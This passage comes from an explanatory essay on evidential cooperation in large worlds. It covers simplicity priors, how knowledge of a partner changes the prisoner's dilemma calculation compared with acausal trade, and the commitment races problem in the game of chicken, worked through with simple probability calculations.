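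One part of their argument doesn't depend on contact. They suggest that agents should give simpler universes a higher prior probability, and a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They prove that an idealised prior of this kind always makes an agent's own policy informative about the rest of the world. An agent in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) could therefore have reason to expect some connection with strangers before observing them. The proof doesn't show that the connection is strong enough to justify cooperating, or that it extends to agents with different values. Such a prior also depends on the language an agent uses to describe universes, so Ann and a distant alien could both follow this advice and start from different priors.

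### Does it help to know more about a partner?

Agents in ECL know, at most, that similar agents probably exist. They have no code to read, no shared oracle, no similarity score and no record of past moves, so they can't make their cooperation conditional on what a particular stranger does. Ann could build a model of a typical distant civilisation and copy the model's move. But the real civilisation's choice would depend on hers only if it resembled her or was also modelling her. If they were modelling each other, they would be engaged in acausal trade rather than ECL.

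Suppose Bob cooperates if and only if he predicts that Ann will, and his prediction is right with probability *r* whatever she does. Then *p* is *r* and *q* is 1 − *r*. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, *p* − *q* must exceed 1/2, so *r* must be above 3/4. Ann therefore wants Bob to know a lot about her, and she needs to know enough about him to recognise his policy.

*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* suggests that knowing a lot about a partner helps acausal trade but can hurt ECL. This is because independent evidence about Bob narrows the gap between *p* and *q*. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, so Ann should cooperate. She then finds separate evidence that is 19 times as likely if Bob cooperates as if he defects. This raises *p* to about 0.99 and *q* to about 0.68. The gap shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.32, so she should now defect, even though Bob is more likely to cooperate than she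 previously thought.

But this applies only to some kinds of knowledge. Ann can learn what Bob values, or what he can do for others, and so learn how to help him without learning whether he will help her. Learning that he finds the same arguments persuasive as she does may even raise *p* − *q*. Detailed knowledge is less of a problem for a trader, because even if Ann knows that Bob's policy is to match her, his act still depends on hers.

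### The race to commit first

Mutual prediction also gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought much. Daniel Kokotajlo described this in 2019 as the commitment races problem. In the game of chicken, if Bob predicts that Ann has irrevocably committed to driving straight, he swerves, and she gets 3 while he gets 1. She is therefore tempted to commit before she learns anything about him. If he reasons the same way, they crash and both get 0.

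Agents in different parts of the universe share no clock, but they could still race to commit first. An agent is first if it commits before working out what the other will do, so the agent that thinks less wins. Being able to predict others can even be a weakness, because an agent that can foresee a threat and adapts to it gives others a reason to make the threat.

Similarity makes such a race less attractive to an evidentialist. Suppose Ann thinks there is a probability *c* that Bob will do the same as she does about committing, and that otherwise he will do the opposite. An agent that hasn't committed swerves. Then:

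- committing is worth *c* × 0 + (1 − *c*) × 3, or 3 − 3*c*
- holding back is worth *c* × 2 + (1 − *c*) × 1, or 1 + *c*

Ann should hold back when *c* is above 1/2. Agents in ECL have even less reason to race, because a stranger who can't predict Ann's commitment won't swerve in response to it. The danger is greatest for agents who can predict each other well but don't think alike.
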